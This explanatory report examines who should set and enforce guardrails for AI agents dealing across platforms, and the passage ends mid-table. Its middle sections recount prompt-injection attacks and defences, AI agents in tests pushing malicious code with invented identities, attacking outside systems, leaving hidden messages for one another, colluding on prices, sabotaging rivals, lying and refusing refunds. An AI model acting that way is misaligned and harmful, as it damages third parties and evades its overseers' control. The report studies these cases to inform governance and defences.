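# Who should set and enforce safety guardrails for AI agents that interact across platforms

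## Agents, guardrails and the limits of one owner's reach

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it carry out a task in steps. It plans, acts through tools such as a web browser or a payment card, observes the result and repeats. Companies and individuals use agents to write code, answer customers, book travel and buy goods. Some of these agents now interact with agents that someone else runs on a different model and platform.

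Each organisation can restrict its own agent but not the agents it deals with. A retailer may carefully instruct and monitor its sales agent and still know almost nothing about the buyer's agent. Someone has to decide what agents may do to one another and enforce that decision. The candidates include the company that makes or hosts the agents, a group of companies acting together, a standards body and the state.

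### How an agent works and who can govern it

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, divide an agent into a model, a harness and a scaffold. The language model does the planning: from its instructions and a record of what has happened so far, it produces text that names the next step. The harness is the program that turns this text into an action, say a search or an order, and feeds the outcome back to the model. The scaffold is extra software that supplies particular tools, memory and access to services. Then the cycle starts again. Software that answers one question and stops has no such cycle, so it does not count as an agent. (Words like "plan" and "negotiate" describe what the software puts out. They imply nothing about a mind behind it.)

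An owner can also step in through the harness. The harness can pause for a person's approval before an action, and the less often it pauses, the more autonomy the agent has. It can check the agent's permissions before every action or once at the start of the job.

The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. Principals can apply some of what they know about managing people to agents. Reid and colleagues mention narrow permissions, audit trails and the rule that nobody should both propose and approve a large payment. Other management habits don't carry over, because agents can act faster than a supervisor can read, and if a company runs a thousand copies of one agent, every copy has the same flaws. The threat of dismissal also does not deter a program, which is why Reid and colleagues want an identifiable person or organisation to answer for each agent.

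Several bodies have some hold on what an agent does:

- The model developer trains the model inside the agent.
- The deploying organisation runs the agent, gives it instructions and permissions, and answers for it.
- The host platform operates the marketplace, app or service on which agents meet.
- The steward of a protocol maintains a published format that lets agents exchange messages, identify themselves or use tools.
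- The state makes law and runs the courts.

One company can fill more than one of these roles. Amazon supplies software for building agents and also runs a marketplace where retailers' automated pricing systems compete.

### Setting a rule, enforcing it and judging disputes

The word "govern" covers three separate powers over agents. Setting a rule means deciding what agents may do. Enforcing it means blocking forbidden actions or penalising them afterwards. Judging means settling disputes about what happened and who bears the loss.

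Payment cards show how different parties can set a rule, enforce it and settle disputes. In September 2026 Mastercard launched an option that lets people give an agent a virtual card and allow it to shop online without asking before each purchase, as Sataua (2026) reported in *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout*. The cardholder can set a spending cap, a list of permitted retailers, or a requirement to ask first. But the cardholder is not there when the agent pays, so the payment system has to apply the cap. If the agent still buys the wrong thing, someone else has to settle the dispute. In an ordinary card dispute, the customer goes first to the issuing bank.

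Mastercard has built a record of what the cardholder authorised, called Verifiable Intent, and told Fortune that it could help to resolve disputes. Someone would still have to weigh that evidence and decide each dispute. When Fortune asked who would be responsible for an incorrect or unauthorised purchase, Mastercard referred again to the record and did not say who would ultimately be responsible for a purchase outside the cardholder's instructions. When the product went on sale, the rule-setter and the enforcement were in place, but the question of who pays was still partly open.

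The three jobs also call for different strengths. The cardholder knows best what the limit should be. Enforcement needs someone present when the money moves, and a fair judgment needs someone without a stake in the outcome. One body can do all three jobs, and this is often convenient, but everyone else must then trust it to do each one properly. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) tested that trust in *Guardrails Between Agents* with a simulated host that cheated.

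### Where a guardrail can sit

A guardrail is any rule or mechanism that limits what an agent does. Hyland-Wood and colleagues distinguish three places to put one: in the model, around a single agent, and at the interaction point, where one agent's action affects another agent or its owner.

A model developer builds guardrails into a model by training it to refuse certain requests, and every agent built on that model inherits the tendency to refuse. This gives the developer a very wide reach, across thousands of companies it has never dealt with, but the training doesn't guarantee refusal. Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite work by Nasr and others, who attacked 12 recent defences against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to act against its training) and prompt injection (text placed where an agent will read it and mistake it for an instruction). The attacks got past most of the 12 defences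 more than 90% of the time.

The organisation that deploys an agent owns the guardrails around it. These include written instructions, monitors, a sandbox that isolates the agent from other systems, and software that blocks listed actions. One such tool, safeagents from the AI company Hugging Face, sits between an agent and its model and checks each tool call before the agent's software runs it. This is more reliable than a written instruction, which a model sometimes ignores, but the owner runs the tool and can switch it off. The tool protects the owner from its own agent but gives the counterparty (the other agent in an interaction and the organisation behind it) nothing it can check.

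The interaction point is where an order becomes binding or a payment clears. A rule applied there covers every agent that comes through, whatever its model or its owner's instructions. On a marketplace, the host platform controls this point. The parties can also control it jointly through a shared record, a log of signed actions that every party holds and checks for itself. Hyland-Wood and colleagues favour the shared record, and two of the three designed the protocol they use for it. When two agents meet on the open web, there may be nobody in control of the interaction point.

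They argue, roughly, that guardrails belong there because perfecting each agent separately would not resolve conflicts between agents with different owners. Even if every owner's safeguards worked perfectly and each agent did exactly what its owner wanted, the owners would still want different things. A buyer's agent, however obedient, would still serve the buyer and not the seller.

This argument seems right, but it supports a bit less than a shared record for everything. Buyers and sellers want different things every day, usually without harm. Two firms that trust each other can sign a contract and each police its own agent. The argument applies when they lack that trust, or when neither can tell whether the other keeps its word, because then the limit has to come from something that binds both.

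Interaction-point guardrails are also limited, since they can block only what they can detect. A payment above a cap is easy to spot, but a misleading sales pitch made up entirely of permitted messages is hard to spot. Hyland-Wood and colleagues accept this limit and leave such harms to training and monitoring.

### Three tiers of common governance

How much these guardrails can achieve depends on what the agents' owners have in common. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into tiers by the minimum shared governance that binds any two interacting agents.

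Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent. It trusts the agents because it deployed them and knows what each one is. It can change any agent's permissions, read all the logs and shut the whole system down. The Australian telecoms company Telstra has tried out a system of this kind, in which agents detect an unplanned outage and move critical network applications to healthy hardware. Controlling every agent does not make a system safe, because agents that pass every test alone can still accept and pass on one another's errors. However, the organisation does not need anyone else's permission to fix such problems.

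In federated governance, several organisations run agents in a shared environment under rules that bind them all. The participants may negotiate those rules, or a single mediating party, such as a marketplace, may set them as terms of entry. The shared framework mediates trust, so companies that know little about each other can still rely to some degree on each other's agents. Reid and colleagues divide the framework into an agreement, covering matters such as obligations, liability and disputes, and an infrastructure of message formats, identity systems and monitoring. Each organisation still controls its own agents under this framework, which applies to the interactions between organisations.

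They compare this with a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems. The flight is routine because both countries share a framework provided by the International Civil Aviation Organization. The organization does not need to direct the aircraft, and neither country needs authority over the other's controllers.

In open environments, no common authority governs the agents that meet, so it is sensible to treat every counterparty as a possible adversary until trust is verified. An organisation can keep its agents out, or give an agent so few tools and such narrow goals that a hostile counterparty can do little with it. An organisation that wants its agent to do more has to rely on polycentric governance, in which several independent authorities govern one domain and none has authority over all of them. Organisations voluntarily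 adopt common standards, and their agents look for counterparties that have adopted them too. Beyond its own agents, an organisation can act only with others. For some failures in open environments, Reid and colleagues find no existing body able to act.

Hyland-Wood and colleagues note that even in open systems, contracts, liability and regulation still apply to the organisations that run agents. These protections help an injured party only if it can find out which organisation to pursue, and agent identity standards do not yet guarantee that it can.

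Reid and colleagues say that an organisation's tier depends on its own decisions about deployment, not on the capability of its agents. Their examples suggest that the organisation has less control over its tier than this implies. A company may build a customer-service agent for human customers and reasonably think of it as a singular system. If a customer then sends an agent to make a complaint, the company's system includes an agent that the company does not govern, has never tested against and may not know is there.

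### How common such dealings were in 2026

Reid and colleagues consulted people at a selection of online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and agent start-ups to find out what organisations were doing by mid-2026. They did not run a survey, so their findings show a pattern without percentages.

Inside firms, agents mostly helped staff with coding, research and scheduling, where a person could review the output or a program could test it. Firms rarely connected agents on purpose, except in coding tools that start several agents to split up a job. Other interactions between agents were more or less accidental, such as when two employees' assistants used the same calendar. Customer-facing agents had narrow jobs, such as extracting information from submitted documents or using a handbook to answer questions. Even in negotiation, one side was usually human. The company Pactum, for example,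 supplies agents that bargain within set limits with Walmart's suppliers, which still use human negotiators.

Private users were bolder than companies. OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework released in January 2026, let people build agents that worked on the open web, where they could handle a flight check-in, deal with a company's customer-service system or look after their owner's accounts. These agents had no register of acceptable counterparties, and private users could switch them on without the risk-department review that a company's agent has to pass.

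Agents were also paying for things. Mastercard's Agent Pay reached Australia in January 2026, for holders of some Commonwealth Bank and Westpac cards. Forter, a company that screens online orders for fraud, reported in *Agentic BFCM* (2026) that agents placed 197 times as many orders during the American Black Friday sales in November as in the 2025 peak season, across the merchants in its data. About 20% of these orders went through a commerce protocol.

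The growth started from almost nothing. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026), drawing on the New York Times, reports that the payment processor Stripe recorded $20 million in agent orders over the same long weekend. That is about 0.05% of the $40 billion in payments of all kinds that Stripe had processed over that weekend a year earlier.

Shoppers' reluctance is one likely reason. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that more than half of adults had used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23% trusted it to handle transactions for them. Visa's chief executive, Ryan McInerney, made the same distinction in September between shopping with AI and letting it control payment (*Visa CEO Says AI Shopping Has Arrived but Agentic Payments Haven’t*, PYMNTS, 2026). Many agent purchases also don't need a second agent, because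 an agent can fill in an ordinary checkout page.

By December 2026, two agents with different owners could close a deal without human supervision, but this was still unusual. Reid and colleagues see this as a reason to hurry, because they expect shared infrastructure to be cheaper to build now than after large numbers of agents have established ways of interacting without it.

### A purchase above the limit

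Their own example of the problem is a marketplace purchase, so it belongs to the federated tier. A company that needs server hardware sends a procurement agent to negotiate with several suppliers and authorises it to spend up to $20,000. Each supplier has a sales agent that can close deals. Maintenance trouble stretches the negotiation over a few days. Partway through, the person in charge realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it in the company's identity and access management system, the software that records who may do what. But the agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes the deal above $10,000.

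Nobody lied or attacked anything. The supplier may already have shipped goods or set stock aside, and the buyer cannot reverse that alone. In practice, the buyer's recourse is the marketplace's dispute process.

The buyer's company could have prevented this. It alone knew about the new limit, and it could have stopped the purchase without anyone's help. Its software could have rechecked the agent's authority before every important action, or interrupted agents already at work when the limit changed. The company could also have held large purchases for a person to approve, though this would have slowed them down. Each of these guardrails applies to one agent, so up to the moment of sale the example supports better controls by one owner, and shared authority isn't strictly necessary. Once the other side accepts, the owner can no longer stop the purchase on its own.

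The model developer could see much less. If it ran the model on its own servers, the text of the negotiation passed through them, but the corrected limit did not, because it never reached the agent. Without that limit, an order for, say, $15,000 worth of servers looks ordinary. The developer could train its models to ask for new approval before they commit money, which would help every company that uses them, but training could not have given the agent the new limit.

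The supplier saw a willing customer. It could have asked the buyer's company to confirm the order, but a seller has little to gain from giving a customer another chance to back out.

The marketplace probably saw the offers and the acceptance, but it did not see the buyer's internal limit unless the buyer chose to share it. Because it controlled the interaction point, it could add a step to every sale without knowing anybody's limit. Reid and colleagues suggest a confirmation before the deal becomes final and a cooling-off period afterward.

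In one version of the confirmation step, both agents issue a structured statement of the terms before they commit. If the buyer's agent relies on its old authority to prepare that statement, it will repeat the mistake, so the step works only if it forces a new check of the limit or reaches a person who knows the current one. A cooling-off period does not depend on the agent, but someone at the buyer's company has to review the order in time, and the supplier has to wait before it can count on the sale. The marketplace would also judge any dispute, so it would hold all three powers over the sale, while the buyer would control only its own spending limit.

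The organization that maintains the agents' messaging protocol may never see the deals they make. It could add a message field for an agent's spending limit and the time its authority was last checked, so that a marketplace could reject an agent whose authority had not been checked recently. But it could not force the buyer to fill in the field or the marketplace to read it.

The state would normally learn of the purchase only if somebody complained or sued. It could require in advance that every marketplace under its jurisdiction have a confirmation step or a cooling-off period. Afterwards, its courts could decide whether the company must honour a deal that its agent had no authority to make. Reid and colleagues leave to lawyers and regulators the question of how far existing legal doctrine covers what agents do.

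If the same two agents had met on the open web, the buyer's company would have had the same safeguards before the sale. But afterwards it would have had no marketplace to complain to, and it might not have been sure who the supplier was.

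## Do one company's safeguards scale to agents it does not run?

*Who Governs The Agents?* (Fernihough, 2025) argues that proprietary guardrails, which one company builds and controls, cannot scale across an ecosystem of autonomous agents. Fernihough wants open-source communities to write the rules instead. He directs standards and compliance at Orium, a technology company and a founding member of AGNTCY, a group that promotes shared standards for agents. His employer therefore has an interest in the answer, which is a reason to check his claim but not to reject it.

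He offers no measurements, and in both of his examples a company lost track of its own agents, a problem it could have fixed by itself. In one, engineers experimenting with approved language models found that their agents could also start jobs on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, before anyone had adjusted the permissions. In the other, teams added agent features to a project without logs or permission checks. The claim about other people's agents needs evidence from elsewhere and a clearer definition of "scale."

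### What "scale" can mean

A safeguard scales if it keeps working as the system around it grows. A system of agents can grow in several ways, so there are several things to ask about a safeguard:

- Coverage: does it reach more agents, including agents that other organisations run?
- Combinations: if it makes each agent safe alone, does it make a group of them safe?
- Speed and volume: does it keep up when agents act thousands of times an hour?
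- Visibility: can the company see enough of an interaction to know whether it worked?

A safeguard can scale in one respect but not in another. A spending cap can be applied to a million payments as easily as to ten, but it covers only the agents of the company that set it. Training covers every agent built on a model, but it does not let the developer see what a customer's agent agreed to on someone else's server.

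With these meanings apart, the argument behind Fernihough's claim runs roughly as follows:

1. A company's guardrails bind only its own agents.
2. Some harms arise from combinations of agents, even when each agent is safe alone.
3. No company sees the whole of an interaction between agents with different owners.
4. So no company can assure that the interaction is safe.

The conclusion follows only if "assure" means vouching for the whole interaction, including harm to the counterparty and to third parties. A company needs much less control to limit its own losses. It can cap its agent's spending or refuse to deal with strangers. Similarly, a shop that takes payment first doesn't need to know whether its customers are honest. But a buyer's spending cap doesn't protect the seller, and neither side's caution protects third parties harmed by the deal.

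### Whose agents a guardrail binds

For a deploying organisation, whose guardrails stop at its own agent, the premise about coverage is true almost by definition.

The safeguards a developer trains into a model also reach agents the developer does not run, because the model keeps its training wherever it is deployed. If a few developers supply most of the models inside agents, as people in the field commonly assume, a handful of companies can improve the behaviour of agents at thousands of firms without a treaty or a shared standard. Market-share data would show how far this reaches. The consultations by Reid and colleagues give the assumption some support, since the coding agents and agent-building suites named in them come mostly from a few large suppliers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon.

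A test that went wrong provides some of the best evidence for the power of training. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, gave agents a security puzzle on a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it ran the puzzle 122 times across seven models. It left the agents with internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure what the models could do.

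In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations outside the test. AISI counted 19 such actions. Claude Mythos 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, took 17 of them in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code accepted into a public software project and invented identities to pressure the project's maintainer. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with others on the same puzzle, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind.

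The maintainer refused the code. AISI's security team noticed the activity when general network monitoring flagged unusual outgoing traffic, and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. Its investigation found no resulting real-world harm.

Anthropic later replayed the incident in simulation. Hyland-Wood and colleagues, citing Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), report that newer Claude models began the attack in 0% to 13% of replays, compared with 83% for Mythos 5. A marketplace can block a bad action and a court can punish the agent's owner, but only the developer can make the next version of the model less likely to try it, for every customer at once. The filters that AISI switched off for the test normally run on top of the model's training, so ordinary customers get more protection than the test measured.

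AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the newer models behaved better in the replays because their training had improved or because they recognised that they were being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). If recognition explains most of the improvement, the replays reveal little about how the same models act on a real marketplace.

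Research from AISI gives some reason to worry that one company's safeguards will not extend to other companies' agents. For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran simulated replications and read the model's reasoning. Mythos 5 often argued, invalidly, that the people it was targeting were part of a simulation. It also often attacked in settings where, when asked directly, it answered that the attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other developers' models. So the belief that a situation is a test does not fully explain the bad behaviour, and one developer retraining its own model would not have fixed its rivals' models.

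The size of the improvement also varies with the measure. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* mentions another Anthropic assessment, in which Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated runs, down from roughly 80%. Both improvements are large, but a counterparty would still be unwise to drop its own defences because of either one.

Safety training is a less reliable safeguard for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. The developer can't monitor, update or recall a downloaded copy, and whoever holds it can retrain it. Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, notes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that open-weight models depend on refusals as their safeguard and remain highly vulnerable. A firm that wanted an unscrupulous sales agent would have reason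 to choose an open-weight model, so developers have the least control over the owners who most need restraint.

### Defending an agent against strangers' text

Even if a company cannot impose rules on an outside agent, it can protect its own agent from what the outside agent sends. The main danger is prompt injection.

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened on 28 January 2026, shows how much hostile text an agent may meet. Riegler and Gautam (2026), in *Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem*, collected 19,802 posts and 2,812 comments from roughly its first 72 hours. They found that 506 of the posts (2.6%) contained instructions meant for agents that read them. Many of these were petty, such as 60 posts, nearly all duplicates, in which a single account asked other agents to upvote and follow.

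Riegler and Gautam conclude that the manipulation was effective, but they counted only attempts, so their data cannot show how many agents did what the posts asked. In *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale*, an article from Simula, the research laboratory behind the study, Riegler says that people had instructed the most prolific manipulators to behave this way, so the posts do not show agents turning on each other unprompted. His account supports the premise about coverage fairly well, since no safeguard on one person's agent stops another owner from giving hostile instructions to theirs.

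The Decoder's *Moltbook, the thriving social network for AI agents* reports that researchers at Zenity Labs published posts linking to a harmless site of their own, and more than 1,000 distinct agent endpoints visited it within a week. Crude injected commands did not work. The test mainly shows that a stranger can get text in front of many agents and get them to take a small action such as following a link, which is much less serious than emptying a bank account.

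*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an agent that refused to pass injected instructions on to other agents, even after someone other than its owner tried more than 14 variations of the request. This is evidence from only one agent and one kind of attack, but it supports putting safeguards inside the model.

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, ran a larger test on a team of six agents that analysed financial documents. One agent handed out the work, and the others fetched company filings, ran calculations, analysed the results, checked compliance and wrote the output. The researchers planted instructions in 14 ways and tried each one 50 times. At first, the agents' only protection was a system prompt (the standing instructions an owner gives a model) that told them to reject unauthorised requests. Four of the six agents still took at least one action outside their permitted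 scope, and 31.2% of attacks succeeded overall.

Paul and Nandy then added four defences at the boundaries between agents. They signed every message cryptographically and attached a record of its origin, filtered each agent's inputs and outputs, limited each agent to the tools its role required, and used a separate monitor to look for unusual traffic. The overall success rate of attacks fell to 4.2%.

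| How the attack entered | Success with system prompts only | Success with all four defences |
|---|---|---|
| User input | 19% | 3.8% |
| Output of tools and documents | 43% | 4.6% |
| Messages between agents | 31% | 1.2% |
| Manipulation of the coordinating agent | 28% | 3.4% |

The average of the last column over the 14 kinds of attack is about 3.2%, a little better than the headline figure, though the difference does not matter much here. The defences added about a quarter of a second to a job that took 4.8 seconds.

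Hyland-Wood and colleagues group this result with guardrails at the interaction point, but one owner ran all six agents and could install all four defences alone. The experiment is good evidence that written instructions are a weak safeguard. It also shows that a single company can do far better without anyone else's cooperation, which, if anything, counts against Fernihough's claim.

It is less clear how well the defences would work between companies. Paul and Nandy assumed that attackers could plant text but controlled none of the agents. A hostile counterparty controls an agent and can validly sign its messages. A signature proves who wrote a message, but not whether it is safe to act on. Signing also requires both companies to accept the same scheme, which neither can impose on the other. The filters and tool limits carry over better, because a company applies them to its own agent regardless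 of who runs the other one.

Another reason the 4.2% is probably optimistic is that Paul and Nandy used a fixed set of attacks, which they had refined to get past the system prompts. In a review they cite, attackers who adapted to a defence succeeded more than 85% of the time against leading defences. Paul and Nandy also used models from 2024 and reported the worst result of three, so their rates are weak evidence about current models.

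### When every agent is safe and the group is not

Groups of agents can fail even when nobody attacks them. According to Hyland-Wood and colleagues' summary, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., Cooperative AI Foundation, 2025) divides these failures by the agents' objectives. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to work together. In conflict, agents with different goals interfere with each other. In collusion, agents cooperate where they shouldn't, as when rival sellers fix prices.

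The distinction matters because a company's improvement to its agent can reduce one kind of failure and worsen another. An agent that cooperates more readily is better at building software with colleagues, but it may also be better at running a cartel.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) contains experiments on all three. One tested miscoordination in groups of four agents that had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four shared pointed to the wrong option, while facts that individual agents held alone pointed to the right one. None of the agents was dishonest, and a single agent that had all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Over 400 trials per model, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups running other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, which is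 worse than chance.

To test for collusion, Anthropic put three to eight agents in a pricing game. Every agent bought at the same wholesale price and was told to maximise its own profit. With a private channel between them, the agents explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any direct channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public list of offers. Matching prices can also result from ordinary competition, so the explicit agreement is clearer evidence of collusion.

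The owners of these sellers would have had no complaint, because each agent pursued profit as its owner had asked and the cost would fall on shoppers who own none of the agents. A seller that relied only on its own guardrails would have no commercial reason to write one against price fixing, so that guardrail has to come from someone who also answers to the shoppers.

In the experiment on conflict, Anthropic had three copies of the same model each rewrite the same program in a different programming language on a shared server. None knew at the start that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour trials per model. Agents built on every model soon treated the others' work as deliberate interference. They shut down one another's processes, locked one another out of the server and disguised their own code.

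How the fights ended depended heavily on the model. With Mythos 5, 98% of trials ended in a truce, sometimes after one agent had locked the others out. In most trials with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the fight ended by force or never ended. So a developer can improve even how its agents handle conflict, and that finding deserves as much weight as the sabotage.

A truce leaves open whose instructions should prevail. In several Mythos 5 trials, the agents held a performance contest between the languages. The agent working in Rust proposed measures that looked neutral but would probably favour Rust, and the losers gave up the jobs their users had assigned. Inside one company, a manager can accept or overrule that result. If the three users had been rival firms, two firms' agents would have abandoned their work after a contest whose measures probably favoured the winner. Agents in other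 trials stopped and asked for a human to step in, which is sensible when the users share a boss, but rival firms have no such person to ask.

All of these agents were Claude models, and Anthropic could have stopped any trial. The experiments therefore support the premise that safe agents can form an unsafe group, but they don't show what happens when agents from different developers interact. Anthropic expects agents in real-world use to behave in more varied ways, because they will have different backgrounds and will not all run on Claude. That variety might break up some cartels, but it might also make truces harder to reach.

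Making individual agents more reliable still helps, because many group failures start with one agent's mistake. Reid and colleagues cite a study of a chain of agents that planned, carried out and criticised a task. In that study, a flawed plan at the first step was the largest single predictor of failure, and later agents corrected only a small share of the earlier errors. A developer that makes its models more reliable therefore reduces the errors entering such chains, even those it never sees.

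### Seeing the whole interaction

The purchase above the limit supports the premise about visibility, since no party to it saw the whole deal. A company that owns every agent may not see everything either. In an incident that became public in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating attacked the systems of Hugging Face. Anderson recounts that the agents left messages for one another in a shared software store, which nobody had intended as a message board. In some of their reasoning, the agents justified continuing the attack because their peers were doing it. OpenAI had turned off its monitoring for the evaluation. At one point it cleared the messages without detecting what they were, and the agents later set up the board again. Security teams eventually detected the activity, according to Hyland-Wood and colleagues.

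It is unclear how much the group caused its members to misbehave. Anderson thinks the agents would probably have found the messages only if they were already looking for ways to cheat on their task, so the messages may have encouraged behaviour that had already begun. Agents also used methods that others had posted.

Anthropic had a similar problem with its own records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 141,000 transcripts, which found three cases of Claude models gaining unauthorised access to outside systems during tests. The search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth case, from January. Anthropic found them only in August, while collecting material for the independent evaluator METR. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan picked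 out and found no further case of similar or worse severity.

AI can help to review more than 3,000 times as many records as the original search covered, so volume alone may not defeat a company's safeguards. But Anthropic could search these transcripts because they were its own. If half of each interaction had been on a rival's servers, the same effort would have covered only the other half.

A single agent's records can also look harmless while the group is doing damage. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents shared a job queue with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They flooded it with programs that asked for a slot 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the queue accepted 117 jobs. Someone watching one agent would have seen a program retrying its request, but the queue's operator could have seen the flood and limited every agent's requests.

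The organisations involved in the July incident tightened their own procedures. AISI began building finer internet access controls and monitoring that can block actions during a test, and it added checks that tasks can be solved by the intended route. eWeek reports that Anthropic paused some external cyber evaluations and tightened containment and monitoring. These measures apply to the tests that each organisation runs or permits, so they would not have helped the software maintainer against an agent from anyone else.

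The maintainer, however, stopped the malicious code without seeing AISI's logs or knowing which model had written it, because the maintainer controlled what went into the project. This weakens the argument that no company can assure safety because none can see the whole interaction. Someone who controls the right step in an interaction can block a particular harm while knowing very little about the rest. AISI warns against relying on this too much, since several attempts failed narrowly and only because people were vigilant.

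### Many agents, one model

A developer's mistakes can spread as widely as its improvements. In a case Anderson describes from Vending Bench Arena, a test in which agents run competing businesses, Claude lied, formed cartels and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic traced this to training for business tasks and for resistance to hostile agents. When it left that training out of Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared. Anthropic had caused the problem and could fix it alone, but until it did, every agent built on an affected model could have shared the tendency.

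Agents running on the same model also tend to make the same choice at the same moment. When Anthropic started 30 of them on a joint programming project, 18 gave their branches of the code the same name. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both lose if both do it, the agents settled on one strategy and all betrayed one another at the same time. A clash of names is trivial, but purchasing agents that behaved this way could send a large share of buyers to one supplier in the same minute.

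Agents that run on different models can still make the same mistakes. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Kim and others of more than 350 language models, in which two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. On a question with four options, that figure would be a third if the models' errors were independent and evenly spread. A second agent that checks the first is therefore a weaker safeguard than it appears, particularly if both run on the same model.

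Anderson recommends that monitors use a different model from the agents they watch, ideally from a different family, and Reid and colleagues suggest that an organisation check which of its agents share a base model. A company can do both for its own agents, but it can't choose the model behind a counterparty's agent and may not know which one it is. If a buyer uses different models for its purchasing agent and its monitor, a seller's agent may still share the blind spots of one of them.

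## The case for control by a single company

A single company can write a rule and start enforcing it the same day, while a group has to negotiate, which is slow. When several organisations share responsibility for a failure, each can also blame the others. No company can write binding rules for every agent that its own agent meets, but that doesn't mean a group would do the job better.

The case for control by a single company depends heavily on which company it is. A model developer, a host platform and a vendor of control software can all claim to govern agents, but they have different powers, and it is easy to credit one with another's powers.

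### Three companies that could be in charge

The model developer has the widest reach. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) documented 30 prominent agents as they stood at the end of 2025. Almost all ran on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models, so three developers could change the behaviour of most leading products. The index does not measure how much people use each product. Developers also write safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out how they will manage risks from their models. The index found references to such frameworks for half of the 30 agents.

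A host platform can bind agents from every developer, but only on its own site and only if it can tell that they are agents. Amazon threatened legal action against Perplexity, an AI search company, because its Comet browser agent did not identify itself while shopping. According to Staufer and colleagues, only seven of the 30 agents they studied had published stable identifiers and network addresses that a website could check. Six agents presented themselves as ordinary Chrome browsers. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent was the only one that signed its requests cryptographically, so that a site could confirm where they came from.

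The third candidate sells a control layer, which is software that an enterprise uses to control all its agents, whoever supplied them. ServiceNow, which makes software for running company workflows, sells one called AI Control Tower. In October 2026 it added AI Passport, a signed credential that lists an agent's identity, its permitted actions, the systems it may enter and the owner responsible for it. The software checks these permissions while the agent works. *ServiceNow adds AI agent controls and employee automation tools* (Gillin, 2026) describes a demonstration in which ServiceNow limited another supplier's customer-service agent to refunds below $25. The software let an $18 refund through automatically but blocked a $40 one because a person has to review refunds that large.

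The chipmaker NVIDIA launched its Open Agent Safety Platform in September 2026. One part, OpenShell, is an open-source program that runs each agent in a sandbox. In *NVIDIA Launches Open Platform to Secure Autonomous AI Agents*, Mascellino (2026) explains that a supervisor program attached to each sandbox checks the agent's outgoing requests against a policy. By default, OpenShell denies any access the policy does not grant. An optional second part, Sentry, watches the agent from a separate processor outside the agent's software environment. NVIDIA says Sentry can quarantine an agent within milliseconds.

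With both products, the vendor supplies most of the enforcement and the customer writes most of the rules. ServiceNow's software can block a refund above $25, but the customer has to decide whether $25 is the right limit.

### The argument for one company

The argument starts with accountability. *Centralise control of AI with a platform approach* (Burrows, 2026), written on behalf of OpenText, another software company, makes this case. In it, OpenText director Thabiso Hlatshwayo imagines an organisation with hundreds of agents from different suppliers. Somebody has to know who authorised each agent, what it may do, when a person must approve an action and how to audit the result. A single central platform keeps this information in one place. AI Passport also attaches an owner to each agent.

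One company can also react quickly. In *ServiceNow says AI agent kill switches need business context* (Anthony, 2026), ServiceNow's Bhakti Pitre describes an agent allowed to offer a 10% discount that starts offering 100% after a prompt injection. Every sale then costs the shop money, and there is no time to consult anyone else. A company that controls the agent's credentials can pause it by cancelling its current session, restrict it to approved tools, or shut it out altogether.

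A single company can also use information that outsiders don't have. A developer can inspect its model's internals and retrain the model. OpenAI controls both the model and the software around it in ChatGPT Agent, so it can design the two to work together. For example, the agent works on a virtual computer with limited network access and needs the user's approval at checkout. A control-layer vendor has records of how companies work. ServiceNow (2026) reports that its systems run 100 billion workflows a year, and claims that standalone governance tools cannot replicate what it builds on that data.

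A single controller can also apply the same rule everywhere. HDFC Bank, India's largest private-sector bank, uses Control Tower as the common layer over its AI in IT and risk management, according to Rediff's *ServiceNow Enhances AI Control Tower For Enterprise Governance* (2026). Staff and customers are better off if a spending limit doesn't depend on which supplier's agent does the job.

Finally, a company that sells safe agents has a commercial reason to keep them safe. NVIDIA (2026) compares agents with the early web, where encrypted connections and browser sandboxes made people willing to shop online, and argues that security sped up innovation. Vendors should also want to avoid a scandal because they have so much to gain from AI. In *ServiceNow's AI Playbook* (Kovar, 2026), the ServiceNow executive Paul Fipps puts the market that AI opens to the company at $600 billion.

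This argument strongly supports some kind of central control inside an enterprise. It gives weaker support for one company governing dealings between enterprises, partly because none of the three candidates has all of these advantages.

| | Model developer | Host platform | Control-layer vendor |
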